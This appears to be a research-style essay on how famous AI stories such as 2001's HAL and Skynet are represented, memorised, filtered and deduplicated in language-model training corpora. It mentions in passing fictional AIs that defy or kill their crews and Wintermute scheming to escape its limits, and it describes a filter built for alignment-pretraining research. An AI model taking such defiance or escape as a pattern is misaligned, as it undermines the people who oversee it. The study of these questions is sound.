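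Some writers explain HAL's behaviour in a way that no version of the story does. In 1999 Apple recreated HAL for the advertisement "It was a bug, Dave", which implied that the Y2K bug, a fault in how older software handled dates after 1999, had caused HAL's behaviour, and that a Macintosh would not have had the problem. In this version HAL has a technical fault, so it isn't really defying anyone.

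A summary can reverse a trope by leaving out the reason for an act. "The Terminator defies John's order and is lowered into molten steel" accurately describes the ending of *Terminator 2*, but a newcomer might take it for a punishment rather than a self-sacrifice. This is especially likely when an AI is right to disobey, because readers usually need the reason to see that it was right. Wrongful defiance is often clear without a reason, since few readers need to know HAL's motive to disapprove of him killing the crew.

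Applying a catalogue's codes for *2001* to every page that mentions the film would therefore be a mistake. Of a thousand such pages, 300 might describe HAL's defiance, 50 might explain it and 650 might do neither. These numbers are invented. Estimating the real ones would require reading a sample of the pages and coding the content of each.

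## How unevenly the web and open corpora cover AI stories

Nobody appears to have measured how much text about each AI story a training corpus contains. Researchers have tested which novels and film scripts some models have memorized, and the tests of novels show that models have memorized a few famous books far better than the rest. Researchers have also searched a corpus for pages about AI with a long list of keywords, but those results are harder to interpret. New tools can count any phrase in trillions of words, but nobody seems to have published a count of HAL or Skynet made with them.

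### Novels that GPT-4 had memorised

OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 on, so *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tested what the two models had memorized. The test covered 571 works of English-language fiction from 1749 to 2020, including classics, bestsellers, prize nominees, novels by Black authors, fiction from outside Britain and the United States, and genre fiction.

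The researchers took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each book, each containing one person's name and no other names. They hid the name and asked the model to supply it. In one passage, a door opens and somebody in a hat comes in with a cup of tea. The answer is Gerty, which nobody could work out from the passage alone. One of the researchers tried the task and got none right, and answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model had memorised the book's wording.

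GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first *Harry Potter* novel. Science fiction and fantasy averaged 23.5%, almost as much as pre-1923 classics (24.4%), which anyone can copy freely. Horror averaged 5.4%, bestsellers 3.3%, and novels by Black authors 1.7%. Of the 20 books in copyright on which GPT-4 scored highest, 12 were science fiction or fantasy. The sample had 99 books spread over five genres, so the science fiction and fantasy average may rest on only about twenty novels, and a few very famous titles could account for much of it.

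At least four of the 50 best-known books in copyright have an AI, robot or artificial person in an important role:

| Novel | Its artificial characters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | Marvin, a depressed robot who grumbles but usually does as he is told | 43% | 17% |
| *Neuromancer* | Wintermute, an AI that schemes to escape its legal limits | 22% | 13% |
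| *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* | Androids who have fled servitude, as in the film *Blade Runner* | 17% | 5% |
| *Return of the Jedi* (the novel of the *Star Wars* film) | C-3PO and R2-D2, robots who help the rebels | 13% | 5% |

With 100 passages per book, the difference between 22% and 17% could easily be due to chance, but 43% is too far above both for chance to explain. *Frankenstein*, whose monster the critic John Thurman compared to HAL, scored 65%. Clarke's novel of *2001* isn't among the 50 books, the lowest of which scored 7%. The best-known of the four novels is a comedy whose robot is miserable but doesn't murder anyone, so stories about machines that kill aren't the only famous ones.

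### Memorisation and copies on the web

Chang and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4 knew a book better when more copies of its text were online. They took a ten-word string from each of ten passages per book and counted exact matches in Google, Bing and two open corpora, C4 and the Pile. They compared the ranking of books by matches with the ranking by GPT-4's score, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

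For books from before 1928, the correlation was 0.74 with Google, 0.70 with Bing and 0.71 with C4. For later books, which include most AI novels, it was only 0.37, 0.41 and 0.36. These relationships are still clear, but how often a modern novel's wording appears in C4 would give only a rough idea of how well GPT-4 knew it.

The number of matches also varied much more than the scores did. Strings from the first *Harry Potter* novel averaged 3,074 results on Google, while strings from *The Hunger Games* averaged 92, a ratio of about 33 to 1. GPT-4's scores on the two books were 76% and 48%, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. No score can exceed 100%, so the test compresses the differences between high-scoring books. The text is probably distributed more unevenly than the scores.

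Extra copies may not be the only cause of the higher scores. The researchers suspect that popularity explains both the copies and the scores, because a widely read book also turns up in library scans, collections of pirated books and academic articles that search engines don't index. Many of the matches for books in copyright came from pages that quote only part of the text. Archive.org, which hosts whole books, supplied the most matches (337), but Goodreads, where readers post reviews and quotations, supplied 234, and study sites such as Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts supplied more than 500 between them. Schools may therefore influence which novels a model scores well on, because study sites publish flashcards and chapter summaries for the books schools assign.

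The famous books also affected the models' answers about other books. Wrong guesses were nearly four times as likely to be names associated with the books the models had memorized best as with those they had memorized least. This is direct evidence, though only from characters' names, that heavily repeated fiction can show up in a model's output where it doesn't belong.

The test measures how well a model knows a work's own wording. A story like *The Terminator* could therefore get a low score even if the web held millions of reviews, jokes about Skynet and plot summaries in fresh words, because these would hardly raise it.

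### Film scripts and newer models

Beguš, whose crowdworkers continued a story about an artificial human, also ran the name test on film scripts. She concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both memorised every film or series script she tried, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Blade Runner*, *Ex Machina*, *Her* and *I'm a Cyborg, But That's OK*, a Korean film from 2006.

The result is useful because it concerns the two films directly, but it can't show that a model knows *The Terminator* better than a less famous film, because she didn't score the works and classed every script as memorised. It does suggest that having a script online is enough for a model to learn some of it, even when the film has a fairly small audience in English. The uneven coverage of films may therefore come mostly from the writing about them.

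All of these tests used models from 2023. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers newer models whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers moved through each book in short steps and tested at each point whether a model could continue the real text. On some books, Meta's Llama 3 and later Llama models had memorised about ten times as much as the researchers had expected in the worst case.

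The books that yielded large amounts of text include public-domain classics by Lewis Carroll and James Joyce and copyrighted works by J.K. Rowling, J.R.R. Tolkien and Albert Camus. Most experiments tested one short stretch at a time, which is easier than reciting a novel. But the researchers also reconstructed a highly memorised book by giving the model a single opening passage and letting it continue from its own output.

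These results make it unlikely that GPT-4's memorisation of popular fiction was peculiar to one company's early models. They don't rank AI stories, and heavy memorisation of some books doesn't mean the models have memorised most books as thoroughly.

### A keyword filter that flagged 9.30% of a corpus

A memory test can't find reviews, jokes and forum posts, but a search of the corpus can. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, searched 500 billion tokens of web text for pages about AI, because they wanted to train models with and without such pages and compare how they behaved. They wrote a list of 685 terms in nine categories:

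| Category | Number of terms | Examples | Rule for flagging a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional AIs | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Any one term |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | Redwood Research | Any one term |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Any one term |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, transformer | Any one term |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | Only with a term from one of the four categories below |
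| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Only with an intelligent entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Only with an intelligent entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Only with an intelligent entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Only with an intelligent entity |

A single mention of Skynet, or of GLaDOS, the murderous computer in the *Portal* games, is therefore enough to exclude a page. A page about an unnamed robot is excluded only if it also contains a word such as "kills" or "evil".

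The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, or about 46.5 billion tokens, and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Most flagged documents combined a word for an intelligent entity with a negative term. General AI terms were the next most common reason for flagging, and technical phrases such as "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks" were the most common individual keywords.

The 9.30% figure is the share of training data that Tice and colleagues' filter removed, not the share that is AI fiction or even text about hostile AIs. They built the filter to miss as little as possible and accepted that it would remove a lot of harmless text. To design it, they labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed AIs or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They then aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The result is just under that limit,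 so it partly reflects how much text they were willing to lose.

The rules also easily produce false matches. The filter searches a whole document, so the two halves of a match can be thousands of words apart. A school newsletter with "robot" in one article and "goals" in the football report would match. The filter also ignores capital letters. The Transformers films about robots are relevant to AI fiction, but "transformer" can also refer to the related toys, a piece of electrical equipment, or the design behind most language models.

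The researchers print three examples of flagged documents, none about a fictional AI. One is a news report about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on the ethics of military AI. Another is a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a free course on networking. The third is an essay on six kinds of AI that ethical developers should avoid. These examples aren't a random sample, but they fit a list led by technical terms.

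The ranking of reasons gives a rough upper limit on the share of pages that name one of the 32 fictional AIs. The top reason accounts for more than half of the flagged documents and general AI terms come second, so fictional names can be no higher than third. If each document has only one recorded reason, fictional names account for less than a quarter of the flags, or under 2.4% of the corpus. Pages that also triggered another rule could push the share above this limit, depending on how the researchers recorded them. Even if the limit holds, it includes long pages that mention Skynet only once, so the share of text about these characters must be smaller.

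The filter would be a poor tool for comparing stories in any case. Its list of fictional AIs consists of well-known hostile ones, so it would catch a page about a helpful robot only if the page also contained a negative word. An obscure novel about a disobedient computer has no entry in the list. The filter could also miss a joke that borrows HAL's refusal without naming HAL, or a retelling that never calls the machine an AI. The labelled documents came mainly from pages containing science-fiction terms and from writing about AI safety, so they can't be used to estimate how often the filter misses such pages.

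### Counting names in open corpora

The obvious way to compare the stories is to count how often their names occur. Nobody appears to have published counts of "HAL 9000", "Skynet" or "Terminator" in an open corpus, although the tools to produce them have existed for several years.

Even a public corpus can be hard to inspect. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a post by one of the developers of a corpus search engine, explains that the ordinary search function on Hugging Face, a site where many researchers share datasets, doesn't work on collections of a dozen terabytes. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced the developer's engine, which can look up phrases of any length. Its public interface covers Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

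Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built another set of tools in *What's in My Big Data?* and applied them to ten corpora. Their search tool can count the documents that contain a phrase or a combination of terms. Searching for documents that contain both "Terminator" and "Skynet" would exclude most pages that use "terminator" in another sense.

Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) comes closest to the missing count. To find out where chatbots get their statements about themselves, she counted relevant phrases in the Pile (383 billion tokens by her measure) and Dolma (2.6 trillion). Phrases that report a machine's speech, such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded", occurred 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma, or about 0.36 and 0.54 times per billion tokens. By comparison, "I don't have time" occurred 226 times per billion tokens in the Pile and 366 in Dolma.

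These figures show how rare an exact phrase can be in a huge corpus, but they are not an estimate of how much AI fiction there is. People who write about *2001* use phrases like "HAL said" or "the computer refuses", which would not match the phrases quoted above. Someone could count "HAL 9000" the same way and divide by the same totals. If it occurred 50,000 times in Dolma (an invented number), the rate would be about 19 per billion tokens.

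That number would be harder to interpret than to obtain, because many names have other meanings. "Skynet" is also a series of British military satellites, a terminator is the line between day and night on a planet, and HAL is an Indian aircraft manufacturer. Searching for "HAL 9000" avoids the aircraft but misses every page that only uses the character's short name. Sermanet and colleagues' catalogue of 824 works would supply plenty of titles to search for, but a film called *Her* is almost impossible to count by its title, so a ranking of AI stories by title would partly reflect how distinctive their titles are.

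It also matters whether we count occurrences or documents, since forty uses of "HAL 9000" in one long wiki article give the same number of occurrences as one use in each of forty jokes.

Elazar and colleagues count 286 billion tokens in the Pile, about a quarter fewer than Šekrst does. Much of the difference probably comes from how they divided the text. Elazar and colleagues split it roughly into words and punctuation marks, while Šekrst used the smaller pieces that a Llama 2 model reads. A name that occurs 1,000 times would have a rate of 3.5 per billion tokens by the first count and 2.6 by the second. Comparing HAL's rate in one corpus with Skynet's in another would therefore require counting tokens the same way in both.

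Copies are a larger problem. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the documents in the Pile had an exact duplicate, largely because its creators deliberately repeated some sources. In RedPajama, about half of the documents did. If people copy pages about famous stories more than other pages, a raw count will exaggerate how many different texts exist about those stories. The count may still fairly measure what a model trains on if the developer leaves the copies in.

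### Indirect measures of popularity

Without name counts, the remaining options are indirect, such as asking people which stories come to mind. After Beguš's 250 American crowdworkers had written their stories, some listed works that had influenced them. Ten named *Her*, eight *Ex Machina* and six *Frankenstein*, but apparently only one named *The Terminator*. *2001* isn't on the list, although one story had an artificial human called Hal.

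Beguš had given people the plot of a love story, which helps explain a ranking that would be surprising for AI stories in general. *Her* and *Ex Machina* fit that theme closely, unlike stories about Skynet. The answers show how strongly a question can determine which famous story people think of. Similarly, in a model's training text, a page about romance with machines is likely to mention different films from a page about military robots.

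Search-engine results are easy to collect for any title, and they correlated moderately with GPT-4's memorization of modern novels. But those searches used exact strings from inside each book, so searches for a title or a character may not work as well. Search engines also cover many pages that never enter a training corpus.

Another possible measure is the number of Wikipedia articles about a story and its characters. HAL 9000 and Skynet each have an article, while a novel that sold two hundred copies probably has none. But the number depends partly on editors' habits, since they may give one film separate articles for its characters and music and cover another on a single page.

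Counting encyclopedia articles would also understate how unevenly the web covers these stories, because a story with a thousand times as many reviews, jokes and forum posts as another won't have a thousand times as many articles. No other single site can represent the web either. Elazar and colleagues report that the largest source of pages in C4, the *New York Times*, supplies less than 0.05% of them.

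## What deduplication removes from the text about a famous story

Developers define a copy in different ways when they deduplicate a corpus. Some compare whole documents, while others look for repeated passages, repeated lines or pages with a similar meaning. One method can therefore remove a text about HAL that another would keep.

Five kinds of text about *2001* bring out the differences:

- HAL's nine-word refusal, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," inside many pages that are otherwise unrelated
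- a Wikipedia plot summary that many other sites have copied
- one review that the crawler has saved in dozens of snapshots
- a thousand reviews by a thousand different people
- a paraphrase of the Wikipedia summary, with the same events in new wording

### Exact copies of whole documents

The method that needs the least computation gives each document a hash, a short code that a program computes from the full text. Identical documents have identical hashes, so the program can compare hashes instead of texts and keep one document for each hash. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a version that uses MD5, a common hash function whose output changes completely if a single comma changes.

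The re-crawled review therefore counts as a copy only if the extracted text is the same every time. One new reader comment or an updated list of related articles is enough to keep it from being removed. Mirrors of the Wikipedia summary seldom match exactly either, because each site adds its own headings and menus. Even so, according to *Olmo 3*, the method removed 66% of the documents in that model's pool, leaving 12.7 billion.

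### Documents that share most of their wording

MinHash finds near-duplicates, documents that share most of their wording without being identical. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they used it to build FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Their version has four steps:

1. Split each document into overlapping sequences of five words. "Open the pod bay doors, HAL" contains two: "open the pod bay doors" and "the pod bay doors HAL".
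2. Run every sequence through 112 hash functions, each of which turns it into a number. For each function, keep only the smallest number that the document produces.
3. Divide these 112 minima into 14 buckets of eight.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all eight minima agree in at least one bucket.

The method approximates a quantity called Jaccard similarity. If *A* and *B* are the sets of five-word sequences in two documents, their similarity *s* is the number of sequences in both sets divided by the number in either:

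*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For any one hash function, the chance that the two documents have the same minimum is also *s*. Every sequence in the combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the minima agree only if that sequence occurs in both documents. All the minima in a bucket of *r* therefore agree with probability *s*^*r*. The chance of agreement in at least one of *b* buckets is:

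*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

With *r* = 8 and *b* = 14, two documents that share half of their combined sequences have about a 5% chance of being detected. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used 450 buckets of 20 minima, which makes the cut-off much sharper but requires 9,000 minima for each document. Penedo and colleagues accepted a less sharp cut-off to save computing time.

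| Similarity *s* | Chance of detection, 14 buckets of 8 | Chance of detection, 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Over 99.99% |

Lee and colleagues also checked each match by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other. They accepted a match only if the distance was less than a fifth of the longer document's length.

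Matching documents then form a duplicate cluster. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that if document A matches B, and B matches C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and C don't match each other. Penedo and colleagues kept one randomly chosen document from each cluster.

Whether deduplication detects the copied Wikipedia summary depends on how much other text is on the page. Suppose the summary contains 700 different five-word sequences and two sites each add 100 of their own. Then *s* is 700/900, or 0.78, and the FineWeb settings detect the pair 87% of the time. If each site adds 500 sequences instead, *s* drops to 0.41 and the chance of detection drops to about 1%.

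Those figures are for a single pair of pages, but a famous story has many copies, and a page joins the cluster if it matches any of them. Wide copying therefore makes detection more likely. For pages that share only the summary, the chance of joining approaches 99.7% in the first case and 17% in the second as the number of mirrors grows. (A page can join whenever all eight minima in one of its buckets come from the summary, which for the longer pages has a probability of 1 − (1 − (7/12)^8)^14.) The edit-distance check used by Lee and colleagues would then reject most matches between the longer pages, because they differ in far more than a fifth of their text.

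MinHash hardly affects independent reviews. HAL's refusal contains five five-word sequences, so two 800-word reviews that both quote it and share nothing else have a similarity of about 0.003. Real reviews also share some names and stock phrases, but far too little to count as duplicates.

A paraphrase is almost as likely to survive deduplication. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, had three language models paraphrase 100-token passages. The model that stayed closest to the original wording kept an average of about 29 of each passage's four-token sequences. That is a similarity of roughly 0.18, and at that level the FineWeb settings would detect fewer than one pair in 50,000.

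### Repeated passages and lines

Comparing whole documents misses a summary pasted into a much longer page. Lee and colleagues therefore also searched for any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word in two documents, and removed it from one of them. To find these passages efficiently, they joined the whole corpus into one long sequence and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows. Repeated passages end up next to each other in this sorted list, called a suffix array, so one pass finds them all.

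The two methods overlap a good deal. In Google's C4 corpus, 77% of the documents that MinHash removed contained at least one repeated 50-token passage. But the passage search found more text overall, flagging about 7.2% of C4's tokens, while MinHash flagged 3.0% of its documents as near-duplicates. In a collection of news articles, the figures were 19.4% and 13.6%. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4, although Google had already removed some duplicates.

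HAL's refusal is about 15 tokens long, so this method doesn't remove it, however often it occurs. A page that copies four or five lines of dialogue from the airlock scene, roughly 40 words, could reach the limit and lose them. The pasted Wikipedia summary is well over the limit, so if a blog post quotes it and then discusses the film, the program may delete the summary and keep the discussion. The post would still name *2001*, but a reader who doesn't know the film could no longer learn from it what HAL did.

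Line-based methods can catch much shorter text. *CCNet* (2019) removes repeated paragraphs across the pages of a snapshot, and reports that they make up 70% of the text. Before comparing paragraphs, the program converts them to lower case, replaces numbers with a placeholder, and removes punctuation and accents, so two versions of HAL's refusal that differ only in their commas count as the same. CCNet can remove the refusal as a repeat when a quotation page gives it a paragraph of its own, but not when a joke includes it in a longer paragraph.

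Some developers require several repeated lines in a row. *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a program that slides a window over Icelandic web pages and discards any three consecutive lines that have already appeared together. After whole-document deduplication, this rule reduced the collection from 8.6 to 4.9 gigabytes. Penedo and colleagues attribute a similar three-line rule to C4, while Lee and colleagues say that C4's creators removed repeated paragraphs. A three-line rule keeps HAL's refusal in a joke but removes it from a list of quotations that many sites have copied in the same order.

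Penedo and colleagues tried several line-based rules on FineWeb. Keeping one copy of each repeated line removed 77.8% of the tokens. Another rule removed only repeated lines of ten words or more, then dropped documents with fewer than three sentences left. The ten-word minimum would have exempted HAL's refusal, which is nine words long. Models trained on text filtered by any of these rules did worse on standard tests than models trained without the extra step, so FineWeb doesn't use the rules.

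### Pages with a similar meaning

None of the methods so far can recognise a paraphrase unless it keeps much of the original wording. SemDeDup tries to, by comparing meanings. As *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes it, a small language model first turns each document into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects its content. A program groups the vectors into clusters of roughly similar documents. Within each cluster, it computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors *u* and *v*:

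cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. If a pair scores above a chosen threshold, the program removes one of the two documents.

The result depends heavily on that threshold. *CuraWeb* (2026) gives 0.95 as a typical value. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) uses a looser one, removing documents within a distance of 0.15 of another, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.85 if distance means one minus the cosine. This step and MinHash together removed about 80% of a collection of documents about manufacturing, but that figure combines the effects of both methods. A close paraphrase of a plot summary might well score between 0.85 and 0.95.

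A thousand independent reviews of *2001* would probably survive a threshold of 0.95, since a review about HAL's motives and one about the music differ in meaning as well as wording. D4 is more likely to remove some of them. It applies MinHash and SemDeDup, groups the remaining documents again, and removes the most typical ones, which are closest to the centre of each group. *D4* (2023) explains that SemDeDup and this last step both remove documents from regions where many similar ones lie close together.

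A famous film could easily have enough reviews to form such a region, unlike an obscure novel with only three. D4 might therefore reduce the advantage of famous stories even in text that people wrote independently. However, its groups may be too broad for this. If one group covers film reviews in general, D4 will remove typical reviews of any film, famous or not. Nobody appears to have tested D4 on writing about a single story.

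CuraWeb replaces the fixed threshold with a penalty that accumulates as a document matches others at a similarity of 0.90 or above. One close match no longer removes a document immediately. A summary with hundreds of close matches should therefore accumulate penalties much faster than a summary with one.

### How the five texts fare

The outcomes in the table are for a program that compares all the copies with one another. An asterisk marks outcomes that researchers have observed in other web text, though none of these observations concerns films in particular. The other outcomes are deductions from the rules.

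| Text | Exact hash | MinHash | 50-token passages | Repeated lines | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL's refusal in unrelated pages | All stay | All stay | All stay | Copies on a line of their own may go | All stay |
| Copied Wikipedia summary | Only identical pages go | One stays if the sites add little text* | One stays | One stays | One stays if the sites add little text |
| Re-crawled review | One stays if nothing on the page changed | One stays, plus some edited versions* | One stays | One stays | One stays, and most edited versions go* |
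| A thousand independent reviews | All stay | All stay | All stay, without long shared quotations | All stay, without shared lines | Most stay, but D4 may thin them out |
| Paraphrased summary | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Depends on the threshold |

The asterisk for the copied summary is based on Lee and colleagues' finding that many near-duplicates in their news collection were the same article on several sites. The other two asterisks are based partly on CuraWeb, which examined the text left after deduplication by matching wording. One of the two main kinds of redundancy it found was copies of the same page from different dates, with updates or formatting changes large enough to prevent a match.

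Deduplication removes far more copied text than independently written text. This reduces the lead of famous stories but does not eliminate it, because people have also written far more original text about them. If a novel has one review and a film has a thousand independent reviews, the film still has a thousand times as many after deduplication, unless the method compares meanings.

Deduplication also changes the mix of text about each story. Because people copy plot summaries more than jokes and passing references, removing copies could leave a larger proportion of text that mentions HAL, for example, without explaining its actions.

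### One snapshot at a time or all of them together

The table's assumption often fails for web data, because a developer can deduplicate each crawl snapshot separately. A page that appears once in each of 50 snapshots has no duplicate within any of them, so all 50 copies stay.

Penedo and colleagues first compared all 96 snapshots together. They started with the newest and worked backwards, dropping documents that matched one they had already processed. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. To their surprise, a model trained on a sample of the remaining text did little better than one trained on text with the duplicates left in.

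To find out why, the researchers trained two models on text from a 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept. The other used 171 billion tokens from the text it had removed, which the researchers first deduplicated on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. When the researchers looked at the kept text, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years and so have newer copies, while much of what is unique to an old snapshot is junk.

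"The FineWeb Datasets" reports that running MinHash on each Common Crawl snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models than deduplicating across all snapshots together. The paper's hypothesis is that deduplication helps mainly by removing copies from clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents. Removing copies from clusters smaller than about 100 documents, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm.

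An unedited *Terminator* review from 2012 could have up to 96 copies in FineWeb, but would have only one if the developers had compared the snapshots with one another. Few pages come close to that maximum. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 79 million English state media articles from FineWeb, which come from only 21 million distinct addresses, or about 3.8 copies per address. When Penedo and colleagues kept one document per address across all of FineWeb, they removed 71.5% of the tokens, which implies a similar average of about 3.5 versions.

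Some text repeats more often than that. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) describes a training set of BBC articles with 15.2 million entries but only 2.07 million distinct texts, each of which occurred between 1 and 64 times, or about seven times on average. The cause isn't clear, so the repetition may not come from repeated crawling.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately also preserves some of the effect of copying between sites. Suppose the crawler has a 30% chance of saving any given page in each snapshot. A summary on one site would appear in about 29 of the 96 snapshots. If ten sites had exact copies, at least one copy would appear in about 93 snapshots, and the program would keep one from each. Ten times as many sites would therefore yield about three times as much text. Without deduplication they would yield ten times as much, and with deduplication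 across all snapshots they would yield the same amount as one site. These numbers are invented, and real crawls don't choose pages independently, but separate deduplication should still favour text that is available somewhere in nearly every snapshot.

A model may not train on all the stored copies. If a developer takes a random sample of 350 billion tokens from the 20 trillion, as Penedo and colleagues did for their larger tests, a page with 96 copies will appear in the sample 1.7 times on average. In a run that uses all 20 trillion tokens, the model will train on the page 96 times. A test on a small sample can therefore miss repetition that matters in a full-scale run.

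### What developers do now

Developers had not agreed on a deduplication method in reports from 2025 and 2026, though several now compare documents across their entire collection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the data for an open model from the AI company Reflection, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection removed exact copies, used MinHash to find likely near-duplicates, and checked these by edit distance. It did this within each source and across the whole mixture, so most of the 96 copies of the *Terminator* review should disappear.

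When two documents match, Reflection's program ranks them by source priority and text quality, then removes the lower-ranked one. Wikipedia probably ranks above the sites that copy it, so its plot summary would stay and the copies would be removed. The developers accepted some false matches for speed, and sometimes skipped the edit-distance check for very repetitive clusters and very long documents. Full film scripts and heavily copied summaries are likely to fall under these exceptions, so the program may be more likely to remove a distinct version of them by mistake.

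Olmo 3's developers combined three deduplication methods. They first removed exact copies across the whole pool. They then split the remaining documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately, which eliminated another 24%. If they assigned documents to parts at random, two near-duplicates had only a one in 32 chance of being compared, and a summary with a thousand slightly different mirrors would keep about 32 copies. Finally, they searched for repeated passages of 500 bytes, or about 80 English words, again in separate parts. HAL's refusal is 44 bytes long, too short for this search to match on its own.

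*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes the company Zyphra's system for deduplicating collections that keep growing. It compares each new release of data with all earlier ones, and the paper reports that Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion documents. The system doesn't chain matches into clusters as FineWeb does, because common menu text could link huge numbers of otherwise unrelated pages.

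Zyphra's system keeps the copy that arrived first. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the most recently crawled copy, so fewer than 20% of the pages from around 2020 survived. This choice can affect what a model learns about a story. If editors later added Clarke's explanation of HAL's motive to a page about HAL, and the two versions were similar enough to match, Zyphra's rule would keep the version without the explanation.

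Other developers still deduplicate one collection at a time. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese, applies MinHash to each source separately and records the size of each cluster so that developers can later repeat widely copied documents. Industry also uses deduplication by meaning. *SieveIVF* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent that compares vectors to deduplicate data for models that handle both images and text.

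Developers usually choose among these methods by test scores, and the differences can be small. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) compared four set-ups using a one-billion-parameter model and reported average scores between 47.8% and 49.2%. Set-ups with nearly equal scores could still leave very different amounts of text about *2001*, but none of these reports measures how deduplication changes the balance of topics or stories.

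### Near-duplicates that remain in the corpus

Removing duplicates reduces memorisation. Lee and colleagues found that over 1% of the tokens models produced without a prompt belonged to long passages copied from their training data, and that deduplication cut that share by about 90%. But the near-duplicates that remain still have an effect.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one. They mixed artificial passages of 100 tokens, each with several altered versions, into a set of texts and continued training four small open models on it. They then tested how well each model's probabilities revealed which passages it had trained on, and compared the results with those for exact repeats.

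An altered copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced had 13% to 19%. When the researchers instead inserted a random token after every 20 tokens of the passage, the copy had 83% of the effect. A copied plot summary in which a site has changed a few names and dates will therefore strengthen a model's memory of the original almost as much as an identical copy would.

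Paraphrases had a much weaker effect, between 13% and 34% of an exact copy, and the strongest came from the model whose paraphrases shared the most wording with the original. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones, which damages the meaning, had a larger effect (43%) than any paraphrase. This suggests that memorisation depends mainly on shared wording. A thousand independent reviews of *2001* would barely help a model recite any one of them. They might still teach it what HAL did, but a test of memorised wording can't detect that. The models tested were small and had already completed most of their training, and Shilov and colleagues note that larger models trained from scratch may retain meaning differently.

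Shilov and colleagues then searched for near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-duplicate documents and almost half of the original bytes. More than 700,000 sequences still occurred at least a thousand times. For 100 sequences with about a thousand exact copies each, they scanned 5% of the corpus and scaled up the counts. They estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and over 20,000 within 50 edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

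The same pattern occurs in the Pile. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that almost 30% of the Pile's repeated sequences also had at least one version with at most four tokens changed.

Searching for repeated 50-token passages can miss lightly edited copies, because a few well-spaced changes break every long match. In SlimPajama, such a search would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits of each sequence, and each version has more than 30% of the effect of an exact copy. If these effects add up, which nobody has tested at this scale, they would equal the effect of at least 750 exact copies. A plot summary that hundreds of sites have lightly edited could therefore keep much of its weight in training, even after a developer has removed all but one of its exact copies.

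## How upsampling puts weight back on famous stories

If 500 sites copy a summary of *2001*, thorough deduplication can reduce the copies to a single document, which then counts no more than a summary that nobody copied. Some developers partly reverse this by recording the size of each duplicate cluster, keeping one document from it, and training the model on that document several times if the cluster was large enough. This is called rehydration, and it is the most direct form of popularity weighting because the weight depends on the number of copies.

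Other steps change how often a model trains on text about these stories. Developers may repeat whole sources such as Wikipedia, select pages by quality or topic, or have another model write new versions of a page.

### Weights based on the number of copies

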